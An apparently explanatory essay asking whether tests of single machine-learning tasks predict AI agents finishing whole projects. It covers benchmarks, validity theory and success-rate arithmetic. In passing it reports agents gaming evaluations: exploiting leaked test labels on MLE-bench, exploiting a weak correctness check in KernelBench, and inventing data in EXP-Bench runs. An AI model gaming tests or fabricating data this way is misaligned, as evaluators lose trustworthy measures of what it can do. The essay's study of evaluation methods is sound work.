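# Can tests of single tasks predict whether AI agents complete whole machine-learning projects?

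## Component tasks, bounded experiments and whole workflows

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a code editor, a file system and a computer cluster, to work over many steps, reading the result of each step before taking the next. Researchers increasingly test agents on machine-learning work, such as speeding up the code that runs a model, preparing data, or training a model to beat a given score. Most of these tests cover one piece of such work or a short experiment with a fixed goal. Companies, outside evaluators and forecasters then use the scores to judge whether agents could carry out a whole machine-learning project, from infrastructure and data through training to evaluation. How well the scores support that judgement depends partly on what the tests leave out.

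### A small mathematics model, stage by stage

Suppose a team wants a small language model that solves school and competition mathematics. The team first builds the training and serving stack, the software that spreads training over a set of GPUs (the processors on which most large models run) and later runs the finished model to answer questions. The team starts from the hardware, the model design and existing code libraries, and produces a program that runs at a known speed and within known memory limits.

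Next, the team builds the dataset. It collects textbooks, problem sets and worked solutions, removes errors and duplicates, and keeps the final test problems out of the training data. It then saves the data in the format that the training program reads. The training run uses the stack, these files and settings for how fast and how long the model should learn. It produces a checkpoint, a file with the numbers that make up the trained model. For the evaluation, the team loads the checkpoint into the serving half of the stack, gives the model unseen problems and counts the correct answers. The team then has a score and decides whether to release the model or return to an earlier stage.

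The model might solve 20% of the problems when the team had hoped for 50%. The worked solutions in the dataset may be full of mistakes. Or the model may have learned well, but the serving software cuts off every response at 2,000 words while the solutions in the dataset run to 3,000, so the model never reaches its final answer. In the second case, the dataset was sound, the serving software passed its own tests and the training run finished without an error. Someone still has to suspect a mismatch between the dataset and the serving software, check for it, and repeat any work it affected.

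This work between stages is called coordination. It includes handing work from one stage to the next, sharing resources (GPU-hours used to tune the stack are not available for the training run), choosing what to do next, and returning to an earlier stage when a later one exposes a mistake in it. An end-to-end workflow is a project in which each stage uses what earlier stages produced and only the final result counts, so the team gets no credit for a clean dataset if the model cannot add fractions.

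### From a single kernel to a research report

The smallest tests are component tasks, which supply the inputs to one piece of a workflow and score its output alone. *KernelBench* (Ouyang, Guo et al., 2025) contains 250 such tasks involving GPU kernels, the small programs that carry out operations such as multiplying two matrices. The agent receives working code in PyTorch, a standard library for building neural networks, and the exact sizes of the inputs. It must return a faster version that computes the same thing, and it may choose which operations to rewrite and in which programming language. A grading program then feeds five random inputs to both versions, compares the outputs and times the two versions.

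The score combines correctness and speed:

$$\text{fast}_p = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}\left(\text{correct}_i \wedge \text{speedup}_i > p\right)$$

Here N is the number of tasks, the speedup is PyTorch's running time divided by the new kernel's, and the bracketed term is 1 if both conditions hold and 0 otherwise. If an agent writes 60 correct kernels for 100 tasks and 25 of them beat PyTorch, its fast₀ is 60% and its fast₁ is 25%. Models from early 2025 averaged a fast₁ below 20%, a figure that is now out of date. A later re-examination, *KernelBench-Verified* (2026), notes that several groups have independently found weaknesses in the correctness check, a scoring problem that needs separate discussion.

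A KernelBench task corresponds to a small part of the first stage of the mathematics team's work. Whoever set the task has already decided that the kernel is worth rewriting and for which input sizes. The score does not reflect whether the faster version shortens the training run by a day or by a second.

The benchmark's use of "end-to-end" could also mislead readers. Ouyang and colleagues' third level, "End-to-end architectures", consists of 50 complete networks, including the image classifier AlexNet and a small language model, MiniGPT. The term describes the network, and the agent's task is still to make working code faster. The agent never handles a dataset, trains the network or examines what it has learned, so Level 3 is a harder component task.

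A bounded experiment is a short research task with a fixed goal, starting point and budget, and an automatic score. *FML-bench* (Zou, Lam and colleagues, 2026) is an unusually clear example, with 18 tasks on problems such as robustness, privacy and continual learning. The agent gets a task description, a working baseline codebase, its results and a list of the files it may edit. It then has 100 steps, each of which is one run of the validation command, lasting at most 40 minutes on one GPU. The agent sees only validation results while it works. At the end, the benchmark's software runs the best version once on held-out test data and records the improvement over the baseline. Unlike a kernel task with a single attempt, this requires the agent to decide what to try and learn from what failed, but the agent still starts from a working project that someone else built.

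The best-known bounded experiments give the agent less to start from. *MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) uses 75 past competitions from Kaggle, a platform where people compete to build the most accurate predictive model for a given problem. The agent receives the competition's description and dataset, but no starting solution. Within 24 hours it must submit a file of predictions made by a model it has built. The rules forbid it to fill in answers from its own knowledge. A tool tells the agent whether the file is valid, but not how good the predictions are.

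The grader compares the result with the leaderboard of the original human contestants and awards any medal earned under Kaggle's thresholds. Bronze requires a top 40% finish in a competition with fewer than 250 teams and a top 10% finish in one with a thousand or more. The main score is the share of attempts that win any medal. The comparison with people can favor either side, because the human contestants often had weeks or months, while the agents can use methods that did not exist when some of the competitions ran.

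In 2024 the best agent that Chan and colleagues tested won medals in 16.9% of the competitions. *Pro² Agent* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reports 70.7% under the same 24-hour limit and 76.0% with 48 hours, each from a single run on a stronger GPU than the original one. *ScienceFlow* (Huawei's ScienceFlow Team, 2026) reports 70.22 ± 1.18% under the 24-hour limit, so the evidence for a rate near 70% does not depend on a single run. The public leaderboard for OpenAI's *MLE-bench* code has entries only up to February 2026. Its best figure is 61.33%, excluding two agents whose makers acknowledge that the agents exploit leaked test labels.

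A Kaggle competition resembles a small workflow. The agent prepares data, chooses and trains a model and produces a submission, and mistakes in preparing the data lower its final score. The agent must therefore coordinate some steps within the 24 hours. MLE-bench is still a bounded experiment because the organisers settled so much before the agent started. Chan and colleagues say they selected competitions with clear problem statements, clean and well-documented data and a clear metric. They acknowledge that in real AI research and development the problem may be vague, and working out the data and the metric is part of the job. Their introduction nevertheless uses the phrase "end-to-end ML engineering", which is fair for the work from dataset to submission but misleading for a project like the mathematics model.

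Giving an agent more time does not make a test more like a whole workflow either. When Chen and colleagues gave their agent a second day, its medal rate rose by 5.3 percentage points, but it was still working toward goals that someone else had set.

PostTrainBench, on which Chen and colleagues also ran their agent, comes closer to the running example. It pairs four base language models with seven target tests, two of which consist of mathematics problems. The agent must select training data, design a method of further training and deliver a working checkpoint, so the task combines the second and third stages of the mathematics project. On GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, the strongest agent in the published results scored 83.5% on average, against 87.0% for the versions tuned by the models' own makers. On the competition problems of AIME 2025, the agent scored 13.3% and the makers' versions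 29.2%. The agent had ten hours on one GPU, a much smaller budget than the professional teams had. PostTrainBench is also a bounded experiment, though a wide one, because the agent is given the base model, the target test and the budget. It does not have to decide whether AIME problems are the right target or build its own test.

*AstaBench* (Bragg, D'Arcy and colleagues, 2025), a suite of eleven tests of scientific research, includes one that is closer to a whole workflow, E2E-Bench-Hard. The agent receives a research task in AI or language processing. A program generates these tasks from trends in highly cited papers, and human experts discard or repair the infeasible ones. The agent must plan and design an experiment, write and run the code, analyse the results and submit a report along with the code and the files that the experiment produced. A language model grades the work against a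 list of requirements specific to the task, which cover each necessary stage of the research. It checks for evidence of each requirement separately in the report, the code and the files.

Each stage here runs on the agent's own earlier output, so E2E-Bench-Hard is much closer to a whole workflow than MLE-bench is. It still falls short of the mathematics project in some ways. The agent is given an idea to start from, although the suite's description lists forming ideas among the skills tested. The projects probably also need little computation, since Bragg and colleagues removed tasks that need a GPU from another test to keep its demands in line with the rest of the suite. The main score is the average share of requirements that the agent meets, so an agent gets credit for a half-finished project. Only the final result counts in the definition of a workflow, so the stricter measure is the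 share of projects that meet every requirement, which was close to zero for the agents of 2025.

### Why people rely on the small tests

The most obvious obstacle to testing whole projects is cost. One pass through MLE-bench takes 1,800 GPU-hours, the equivalent of one GPU running for 75 days, and the recommended three repetitions triple that. In the original experiments, a single pass by the best model also used 127.5 million input tokens (pieces of words). OpenAI suggests a reduced set of 22 competitions for users who find this too expensive, and Chen and colleagues ran their controlled comparisons on that set. If bounded experiments with one GPU already strain budgets, a test in which an agent builds a stack, assembles a dataset and trains a model several times will rarely be repeated enough to yield a stable number. AstaBench has 900 test problems in short data-science coding but only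 40 in E2E-Bench-Hard, which consists of long projects. Because these projects take so much time and money, Bragg and colleagues let developers compute an agent's answers in advance and submit them for scoring.

Grading gets harder as tasks grow from single components to whole workflows. A program can compare two outputs and measure run time, or check a file of predictions against known answers. Grading a research report requires judging whether the experiment took place and whether the conclusion follows from it. AstaBench uses a language model for this and lists better judging, especially of discovery tasks, as one area for future work.

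Several AI companies have published safety frameworks with capability thresholds, levels of skill at which they intend to apply stronger safeguards, and skill at AI research is among the capabilities they watch. Chan and colleagues worry that agents able to improve their own training code could advance the most capable models much faster than human researchers do, and faster than anyone understands the effects. They proposed MLE-bench as a measure for the frameworks of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. A company has to judge whether a model has reached a threshold by the day it releases the model, so it cannot first watch the model work through a year of whole research projects. For example, in the system card for GPT-5.2-Codex, the safety document that accompanies the model, OpenAI states that the model does not reach the "High" level on AI self-improvement.

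Forecasters of automated AI research have a similar problem, because identifying a trend requires many measurements of the same thing at different dates. The MLE-bench leaderboard has more than two dozen such measurements between October 2024 and February 2026, but records of agents attempting complete projects are few and differ too much from one another to show a trend.

Chan and colleagues wrote in 2024 that a model able to solve a large fraction of MLE-bench can probably carry out many open-ended machine-learning tasks. In the same passage, they asked for further tests closer to the daily work of people who train large language models. Agents now solve a large fraction of the benchmark, winning medals in about 70% of its competitions. This medal rate cannot establish that they can carry out open-ended tasks, because agents were given the goal, the data and the metric in every competition.

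## What it means for a test to predict, and the argument that it does

A test has predictive validity if its scores forecast a separately measured outcome. This is easily confused with what the test contains or what it measures. Open-ended projects include work that no Kaggle competition contains, but the agents with the highest medal rates on MLE-bench might still be the ones that finish such projects, and the benchmark would then have predictive validity.

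### Three kinds of validity

The vocabulary comes from psychology. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, report that a committee on psychological tests had to distinguish several types of validity, each requiring its own kind of research. In a predictive study, as they describe it, the investigator gives the test, obtains an independent measure of the outcome for the same subjects, and computes a correlation. With machine-learning agents, the investigator might give KernelBench to ten agents, have each of them build the small mathematics model several times, and compare the kernel scores with the project results. The two measures have to be independent because, if the project grade included points for fast kernels, part of the correlation would be automatic.

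Content validity is the degree to which a test's tasks resemble the work and cover all of it. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026), which applies these concepts to AI agents, contrasts full coverage with coverage of "an easily measurable subset". MLE-bench covers preparing data and training a model, but not building the software that serves the model.

Construct validity is the degree to which a test's score measures the ability it is meant to measure. If an agent earns a high KernelBench score by exploiting a weak correctness check, the score does not measure its skill at writing kernels. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) cites a review of 445 benchmarks, of which only 53.4% came with any evidence of construct validity and only 16.0% with uncertainty estimates or statistical tests for comparing models.

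A test can have one kind of validity without the others. A trivia quiz has no content validity for the mathematics project, but it would predict the results if the same models happened to be good at both. A test that faithfully copied every stage of the project would have content validity, but it would not predict which agent does best if all the agents passed it. *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (2024) argues that AI evaluators should put predictive validity first, because the purpose of evaluation in AI safety is prediction. The other kinds still matter to a forecaster, because a correlation among last year's agents may not hold for next year's. If the test covers the work and measures the right ability, there is some reason to expect the correlation to hold.

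### Rankings, levels and thresholds

"The test predicts the outcome" can mean several things. Suppose four agents take a set of component tasks and then each attempts 100 whole projects. These numbers are invented:

| Agent | Component tasks passed | Whole projects completed |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 30% |
| B | 80% | 12% |
| C | 70% | 5% |
| D | 60% | 0% |

A test can predict which agents will do better on the workflow (a ranking prediction) or how often, or how well, one agent will succeed (a level prediction). The component-task scores rank these four agents perfectly, but as level predictions they are wrong by 60 to 68 percentage points for every agent.

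A threshold prediction forecasts whether an agent can do the work at all. Agent D passes most of the component tasks but completes no projects, while agent C, which scores ten points higher on those tasks, completes five. Their component scores give no sign of a threshold between them. Even 100 attempts leave some doubt about whether D can complete a project, since an agent with a true success rate of 3% would fail all 100 about one time in twenty.

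If the relation between component scores and project rates were stable, a forecaster could use the scores to calculate the rates, but someone would first have to run the 400 projects to measure that relation.

A company choosing between two agents for the same job needs only a ranking, but to plan how many engineers a project will need, it must know the agent's level of performance. To apply the capability thresholds in their safety frameworks, AI companies need threshold predictions, or level predictions if they care about reliable success.

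Researchers usually measure agreement between two rankings with Spearman's rank correlation. When there are no ties, it is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_{i} d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where n is the number of agents and dᵢ is the difference between agent i's places in the two rankings. It equals 1 when the orders are identical and −1 when one reverses the other, and it is near 0 when they are unrelated. For the four agents above it is 1. If B had completed more projects than A, it would be 0.8.

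ImageNet, a collection of photographs that models must sort into 1,000 classes, ranked image-recognition models correctly but gave inaccurate estimates of how well they would do on new photographs. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, recount how Recht and colleagues collected new photographs by the original procedure and tested established models on them. The models did about 11% to 14% worse than on the old photographs, but their order stayed the same. Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude that ImageNet supports claims about which models classify images better much more securely than claims about their error rates.

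### The argument in five premises

Freiesleben and Zezulka take a procedure from educational testing for judging what can be inferred from a score. A researcher states the inference, lists the conditions that would make it valid, gathers evidence for and against each, and then narrows the inference to fit the evidence. They adopt a comparison of these conditions to the spans of a bridge, because the inference may fail if one condition fails, even if the others hold.

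The inference in question is that an agent which does well on component tasks and bounded experiments will do well on an end-to-end workflow. It rests on five premises:

1. Combination: success of the whole follows from success of the parts by a known rule, such as multiplying the success rates of the stages.
2. Weight: the parts that the tests cover decide the outcome.
3. Transfer: performance under test conditions carries over to the conditions of the project.
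4. Measurement: the test score reflects real success.
5. Completeness: the workflow needs nothing that the parts lack.

Any of these could fail in the mathematics project. Combination fails if the agent trains models well on the clean reference data in a test but badly on the flawed dataset it built. Weight fails if the agent doubles the speed of a kernel that takes 1% of the training time. A kernel test could rank two agents in the wrong order if the weaker kernel writer is better at finding the slow part of the program. Transfer fails if the settings that worked best in a ten-hour run on one GPU do badly in a run a hundred times larger. Measurement fails if test problems have leaked into the training data, making the final score too high. Completeness fails if no component task shows whether the agent would suspect a mismatch between long solutions and serving software that cuts them short.

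*DeployBench* (2026) tests whether agents can take the code of a published research paper and get it running on a bare machine. Five frontier models passed between 7.8% and 51.0% of its 51 tasks. In 102 of the 181 failures, the agent itself decided to stop. Tests of only installing a package or repairing a broken dependency could easily miss this weakness, because the full task also requires the agent to judge whether the whole installation works.

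A ranking prediction needs only weaker versions of the premises. Agents with better scores on the parts must also do better on the whole, but the exact rule for combining those scores isn't needed. Inflated test scores don't change a ranking if they are inflated equally for every agent. Errors of this kind do make a level prediction inaccurate.

### The case from general ability

The strongest case for predicting whole-project performance from single-task tests is that one general ability may lie behind an agent's results on every kind of task. If so, a good test of any part would measure that ability, which would also show in the whole project. A forecaster who wanted only to rank agents would not need to know how the parts combine. The choice of which parts to test would also matter less, since an agent that was better at one would tend to be better at the rest.

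There is good evidence for a common factor of this kind in benchmark scores. Zhu analysed a public leaderboard as of July 6, 2026, using 96 model configurations (models with a particular reasoning or effort setting) that had scores on all twelve chosen benchmarks. Every pair of benchmarks correlated positively, with a mean rank correlation of 0.79. Zhu then applied factor analysis, a method for finding a few hidden quantities that could explain such correlations. In a three-factor version, one factor accounted for 74.5% of the variation the benchmarks shared.

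Zhu also hid one benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other eleven. Four of the benchmarks represent paid professional work or long tasks with tools, so they are the closest to whole projects. When one of these four was hidden, a model's average on the other eleven explained 77% of the variation in its scores on the hidden one. This is impressive, but each prediction drew on the other three benchmarks of the same type. Zhu acknowledges that hiding all four at once would have been a stricter test.

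Other analyses support this. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports a single factor that explains 75% of the variance across 156 models and ten benchmarks, but its scores come from the same leaderboard operator, so it is not fully independent. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) places each model on one capability scale, which it finds predicts benchmark scores well. It also cites an analysis that found a second component, on which models score highly if they are strong at coding but weak at vision and mathematics. That combination could matter to the mathematics team.

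More detailed testing does not always improve a forecast. In *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* (2026), a simple formula used one benchmark score and a few measures of task difficulty to predict whether agents would complete tasks. Adding separate probes of the agents' capabilities barely changed its accuracy. This would be expected if performance depended on a single general ability, but poor probes would produce the same result, and the comparison covered only six models.

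### The evidence from hiring

Employers have long used small tests to predict how well people will do whole jobs. The closest human counterpart to a component task is the work-sample test, in which an applicant does a piece of the job. For example, a garage might ask a mechanic to repair an engine.

Work samples predict job performance, but less well than psychologists once thought. In 1998 Schmidt and Hunter put the correlation at .54. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022) lowered it to .33 in *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection*. Employers observe the job performance only of the people they hire, whose test scores tend to vary less than those of all applicants. This narrower spread, called restriction of range, weakens the correlation. Researchers adjust the correlation upward to correct for it, and Sackett and colleagues found that earlier corrections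 were too large. Their revised figures are .42 for structured interviews and .31 for tests of general cognitive ability, according to the consultancy Master-HR's summary, *New study providing updated validity estimates*.

A correlation of .33 means work-sample scores account for about 11% of the variation in job performance. That makes the test worth using when an employer must choose among many applicants, but its prediction for any one of them could be far off. The correlation also varies across settings, with a standard deviation of .09.

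The hiring figures also bear on the argument from general ability. People's scores on different cognitive tests rise and fall together too, with one component typically accounting for 40% to 60% of the variance, according to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026). Yet the revised correlation between cognitive ability and job performance is only .31, so test scores can correlate strongly with one another and still predict job performance only modestly. Zhu's 77% describes how well benchmarks predict another benchmark, and Zhu leaves open whether the scores would predict independently assessed professional work.

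The comparison between people and agents has limits. A mechanic who repairs the engine probably also knows to ask a question when the instructions make no sense, so an employer can assume many abilities that the test omits. It is less clear which abilities one can assume in an agent. Practice is a problem for tests of both people and agents. Master-HR's *Towards a Fuller Understanding of the Validity of Selection tools* lists work samples among the tests on which applicants can improve through study and practice, and developers can tune an agent for a well-known benchmark without improving it equally at other work.

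### Comparing agents of the same age

Another weakness of the evidence for general ability is that most of it pools models released over a long period. Newer models are better at almost everything, so any two skills that improve with time will correlate across the pooled models, even if the skills have little to do with each other.

Suppose two new agents appear each year and take tests X and Y. In 2024, one scores 20 on X and 30 on Y, and the other scores 30 on X and 20 on Y. The 2025 agents repeat this pattern with every score 30 points higher, and the 2026 agents repeat it with every score another 30 points higher. Across all six agents, the rank correlation between X and Y is 0.83. But in each year, the agent that does better on X does worse on Y, so a company that used X to choose between that year's agents would pick the wrong one for Y.

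Real benchmarks are less extreme. Zhu found that release date accounted for about half of the variation in models' scores on the main factor. When Zhu removed the time trend from every benchmark, the factor's share of common variation fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. This change is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from a 5.3-point rise to a 32.7-point drop. On the central estimate, a strong common factor remains. The adjustment also somewhat understates the support for the argument from general ability, because the time trend it removes includes real progress.

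Kearns's *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) had earlier made a similar adjustment for scale on a different leaderboard. According to Zhu, the adjustment lowered the mean correlation between that leaderboard's tests from 0.64 to 0.48.

Krakauer grouped models by period and analysed each group separately, using four benchmarks. Among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, the first component explained 92% of the variance. Among models from September 2024 onward, it explained 64%. The drop might reflect growing specialisation, as some developers concentrated on reasoning. The later group contained only four models, and Krakauer treats the result as provisional.

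Correlations within one generation would probably be lower in any case, since models of the same age tend to have similar scores, the same restriction of range that affected the hiring studies. If the correlation among this year's agents is weak, the tests give a buyer little help in choosing between them, though they may still measure related abilities. The tests are more useful for forecasting whether the agents of 2028 will handle whole projects better than those of 2026, because the shared improvement over time is evidence for that, but it does not show how well the 2028 agents will do.

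### A competition where the ranking did not hold

*Beyond Static Leaderboards* (Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues, 2026) proposes that leaderboards should rank agents by predictive validity instead of average score. It uses the term more narrowly than Cronbach and Meehl did, to mean the correlation between agents' ranks on a benchmark's scenarios and their ranks on scenarios outside it. It is a position paper with no new experiments, and it concerns agents that help operate and maintain industrial equipment.

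The paper sets out three tests of increasing difficulty. In the easiest, the evaluator splits a benchmark at random and compares the rankings on the two portions. In the next, the evaluator ranks agents on some kinds of equipment, such as chillers, and checks whether the ranking holds for another, such as hydraulic pumps. In the hardest, the evaluator rewords the scenarios, renames machines or adds irrelevant details. Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues state in advance what would count against their argument. For example, they expect rank correlations below 0.85 on at least two of these tests, because higher correlations would mean that existing rankings already carry over well.

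Their most striking evidence comes from a competition that Patel, Shyalika and colleagues (2026) describe in detail in *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge*. Teams tuned their entries on 11 public scenarios, and the organisers then ran each team's best entry on 11 hidden scenarios with unfamiliar types of equipment. Teams improved only the instructions for producing a plan in the planning track, and only the software that carried out the plan in the execution track.

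| | Planning | Execution |
|---|---|---|
| Entries compared | 20 | 13 |
| Mean public score | 54.03 | 54.55 |
| Mean hidden score | 42.73 | 53.15 |
| Rank correlation, public and hidden | 0.69 | −0.13 |

In planning, as in the ImageNet case, the ranking largely held but the average fell. In execution, the average barely moved but the ranking changed substantially. The public leader fell from 72.73 to 45.45, and two teams that had scored 45.45 rose to 63.64. A test can therefore predict the average correctly and still get the ranking wrong.

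The correlation of −0.13 is weaker evidence than its prominence suggests. It was calculated from only 13 execution entries, although the competition had 149 registered teams. Those 13 entries had only five distinct public scores, so many of them were tied in the public ranking. The 95% interval runs from about −0.64 to +0.45, a range that includes both no relation and a moderate positive one. A sample this small can count against near-perfect agreement, but it cannot show that public scores are useless.

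The competition's design also limits what it can show about machine-learning projects. Every entry used the same language model, Llama-3-70B, so the competition could not test whether scores rank different models correctly. Both sets of scenarios were the same kind of test, so comparing them gives evidence about Transfer from familiar to unfamiliar equipment, but does not measure how success on parts relates to success on a larger whole.

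Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues call the execution result "suggestive only" and acknowledge that they have no data connecting rankings to results in deployed systems. Yet their introduction states that aggregate scores do not predict what an operator would see in deployment, which is a stronger claim than the competition can support. Their request that benchmark makers check whether rankings carry over is better supported. They cite an analysis of agents on six benchmarks in which the rank correlations between benchmarks ranged from 0.32 to 0.85, too wide a range to assume in advance that a ranking will transfer.

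### Why failing a part counts for more than passing it

Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues write of their mildest test that "passes are uninformative, failures are damning". A similar but less absolute rule applies to component tasks. If a project cannot succeed without a certain part, the agent cannot complete the project more often than it gets that part right. An agent that produces a usable dataset in 30% of its attempts will complete at most 30% of the projects that need one, assuming the same conditions and no second chances. There is no similarly simple lower limit, because an agent that always produces a usable dataset may still fail every project at a later stage.

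An example with invented numbers shows the difference. Suppose an evaluator thinks a new agent has a 20% chance of being able to carry out the mathematics project. All agents that can do the project would pass a certain component test, but so would 60% of those that can't. If the new agent fails the test, the chance drops to zero. If it passes, the chance rises only to 29%. If 90% of the incapable agents would also pass, a pass raises the chance only to 22%. So once nearly every agent passes a component test, a pass is only weak evidence that an agent can complete the whole project.

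Failing a component test rules out success on the project only if the project requires that component, and many components are not required. An agent that cannot write a fast kernel can use the standard PyTorch version and accept a longer training run. An agent that cannot clean a collection of textbooks may find a public dataset that someone else has cleaned. A person can also step in and fix the serving software, but then the project's success is weak evidence of what the agent could do alone. If one capable agent in ten would fail the component test but complete the project another way, a failure in the example above lowers the chance that the agent can complete the project from 20% to about 6%.

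An agent can also fail because of the test setup. In the industrial competition, 53 of the 300 logged submission attempts failed the platform's conformance checks, for reasons such as faulty packaging, before anyone could judge how well the agents worked. *DeployBench* ran all five models inside the same agent software, OpenHands, and cautions that the results may not apply to other software. An evaluator who wants to use low scores to rule out a dangerous capability therefore has to give the agent good tools and a fair number of attempts first.

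## Combination: from the success of steps to the success of the whole

Suppose an evaluator knows how often an agent gets each step of a project right and wants to know how often it will complete the whole project. The Combination premise holds that a known rule connects the two figures. The simplest candidate is multiplication. If a project has n required steps and the agent succeeds at each with probability p, then

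$$P(\text{complete}) = p^n$$

An agent that gets 95% of steps right would complete 51% of 13-step projects and 8% of 50-step projects. To complete 90% of the 13-step projects, it would need to get 99.2% of steps right.

The rule makes four assumptions, and the small mathematics model could break any of them:

1. Every step is equally difficult. Removing duplicate problems from the dataset is probably easier than finding good training settings.
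2. The steps are independent, so a failure at one does not change the odds at another. But a dataset full of wrong solutions makes a disappointing training run more likely.
3. Nothing gets repaired. In practice the agent may notice that the serving software cuts answers short and fix it.
4. Every step is necessary. The team may be able to release the model even if the training code runs slower than planned.

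Without these assumptions, we can infer very little about full completion from an average step success rate. An agent that gets 82% of steps right would complete 82% of projects if all its failures fell in the other 18%, but none if it made two or three mistakes in every project.

### Research projects with about 13 requirements

AstaBench's E2E-Bench-Hard, in which agents carry a research idea through to a report, can be used to check the multiplication rule because it has figures for both single requirements and whole projects. Bragg and colleagues use the rule to explain why their agents almost never finished. They calculate that an agent with a 70% chance of success on each of ten steps has about a 3% chance of completing all ten. Their best agent, Asta Panda, met 68.2% of requirements on average and completed one of the 40 projects (3%). But the projects average 12.7 required items,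 and a 70% success rate on that many gives about a 1% chance of completing them all. One success in 40 is compatible with either figure.

In September 2026, Li, Yang and colleagues reported a much stronger result in *Qiushi Engine on AstaBench E2E-Bench-Hard*. The agent system they built at Zhejiang University, run with a DeepSeek model, met 416 of the 507 required items (82.1%) and completed 4 of the 40 projects (10%). The product rule gives a completion rate of about 8%.

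Li and colleagues also list how many items each project required, from 8 to 17, and how many the agent met. This allows a finer check. One can apply the rule to each project separately, using the same 82.1% throughout, and add up the results:

| Required items missed | Projects expected under the rule | Projects observed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.5 | 4 |
| One | 9.2 | 8 |
| Two | 11.2 | 11 |
| Three or more | 16.1 | 17 |

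The fit is surprisingly good for such a crude rule, but it can't confirm that the items are independent. With 4 completions in 40 projects, the 95% interval for the true completion rate is about 3% to 24%, and many patterns of dependence would give a rate in that range. The 82.1% also comes from the same 40 projects, so the calculation does not show that anyone could have forecast the result from separate tests.

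The items are yes-or-no questions on a grading checklist, such as whether the agent loaded the right dataset, computed a named metric or repeated the experiment. They also don't form a strict sequence, so an agent that fails to repeat its experiment can still get credit for writing the report. In the mathematics project, by contrast, an agent that never produces a checkpoint has nothing to evaluate.

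Any mistakes by the language model that marks the items also compound. If it wrongly rejected 2% of the items that an agent had met, a perfect agent would be marked as completing only 77% of projects with 12.7 items. Wrong acceptances would raise the rate. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the verdicts do not come from human experts. They also ran their own closed system with their own tools and chose a run mode for each project, so their comparison with Asta Panda is between whole systems under different conditions.

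### The same average with a different outcome

For a given average success rate on steps, differences in difficulty between projects raise the completion rate. Suppose an agent gets 95% of steps right in half of its projects and 69% in the other half. Its average is still 82%, but it completes 52% of the easier projects and about 1% of the harder ones. Its overall completion rate is about 27%, more than three times what the rule gives for a uniform 82%. The Qiushi Engine result is evidence against a split this wide, since an agent with a true completion rate of 27% would rarely complete as few as 4 projects in 40.

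Differences in difficulty within a project have the opposite effect. If an agent has a 95% success rate on half the steps of every project and 69% on the other half, it completes about 7% of projects, slightly less than under the simple rule. In an extreme case, an agent gets each of twelve steps right 89% of the time and always fails the thirteenth, so it also averages 82% but never completes a project. A forecaster therefore needs to know whether the failures come from hard projects or from a hard step that every project contains.

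Repair can help a great deal. If the agent notices and fixes half of its failed steps, its failure rate per step falls from 18% to 9%, and full completion rises from 8% to about 30%. More generally, if r is the share of failures that the agent repairs, then

$$P(\text{complete}) = \left[1-(1-p)(1-r)\right]^n$$

This correction suits a step success rate from tests that allow the agent only one attempt. Applying it to Qiushi Engine's 82.1% would be a mistake, because that figure already includes repairs. The system's own records label 184 of its work steps, or 18%, as repair.

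Repair also takes time that the agent could spend on other requirements. Qiushi Engine met all 16 requirements in the project with the most recorded repairs (25). In another project, it made 22 repairs, mostly to software dependencies and data formats, and still missed five of 15 requirements, including the repeated runs and a test of which parts of the system mattered. Across all 40 projects, the share of work spent on repair had only a weak positive correlation with the score (0.24), and harder projects may need more repair.

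An early error can also cause several later failures. In one project, an agent had to build a system that extracts medication details from clinical text using the language models GPT-3.5 and LLaMA-2. Li and colleagues report that the agent could not access either model. It missed six of the 13 items, including the comparison of model sizes and the statistical tests, and they attribute all six misses to the lack of access. The agent still earned credit for its prompting method and its precision and recall calculations.

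Suppose a project has 13 items, each of which fails 18% of the time. If the failures are independent, 8% of projects are fully completed. If six of the items depend on one resource and always fail together, there are only eight independent chances to fail, and full completion rises to 20%. The average step success rate is the same in both cases, but in the second the failures are concentrated in fewer projects, so more projects have none.

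A forecast from component tests faces the opposite danger. A separate test of statistical analysis would hand the agent a finished set of results, so an agent could pass it and still fail the same item in the medication project, where no such results existed. Kernels that pass their tests one at a time can similarly break when combined. Probability theory has an exact rule that allows for this:

$$P(\text{complete}) = P(S_1)\times P(S_2\mid S_1)\times \cdots \times P(S_n\mid S_1,\ldots,S_{n-1})$$

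Here S₁ is success at the first step, and each later term is the chance of success at a step given that the agent has completed the earlier ones itself. Component tasks do not measure these later terms. For example, if the agent builds a dataset that passes every check but is in an awkward format, it may be less likely to train a good model than a separate training test suggests.

### Partial success without complete experiments

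Earlier benchmarks show the same gap between success on steps and success on the whole, though they tested agents that are now old. *EXP-Bench* (Kon, Liu and colleagues, 2025) contains 461 research tasks drawn from 51 machine-learning papers. The agent received a research question, an outline of the method and the paper's code with the relevant scripts removed. It had 40 minutes to design the experiment, write and run the code, and draw a conclusion. A language model compared the work with the original, and a separate program checked whether the code ran.

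The top-ranked agent, which used OpenAI's o3-mini, met 18.4% of the design criteria and 20.3% of the implementation criteria. It scored 21.0% on its conclusions, and its code ran in 15.0% of the tasks checked. It got everything right in about two of the 420 tasks whose code the evaluators ran, or 0.5%. Multiplying the four earlier figures gives 0.1%. The comparison with 0.5% is rough, because the design and implementation figures include partial credit and the 0.5% is based on only about two successes.

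Kon and colleagues also tightened the criteria one by one and averaged the results across agents. The average score was 20.6% when they excluded only runs that used forbidden shortcuts, such as inventing data. It fell to 3.7% when the design and conclusion also had to be correct, to 0.4% when the implementation did too, and to 0.2% when the code also had to run. About half of the runs that met every other criterion therefore had working code, although no agent's code ran in more than a third of its tasks. This suggests that successes on different steps tend to occur in the same runs, as they would if some tasks were easier than others, but the evidence is only a handful of runs.

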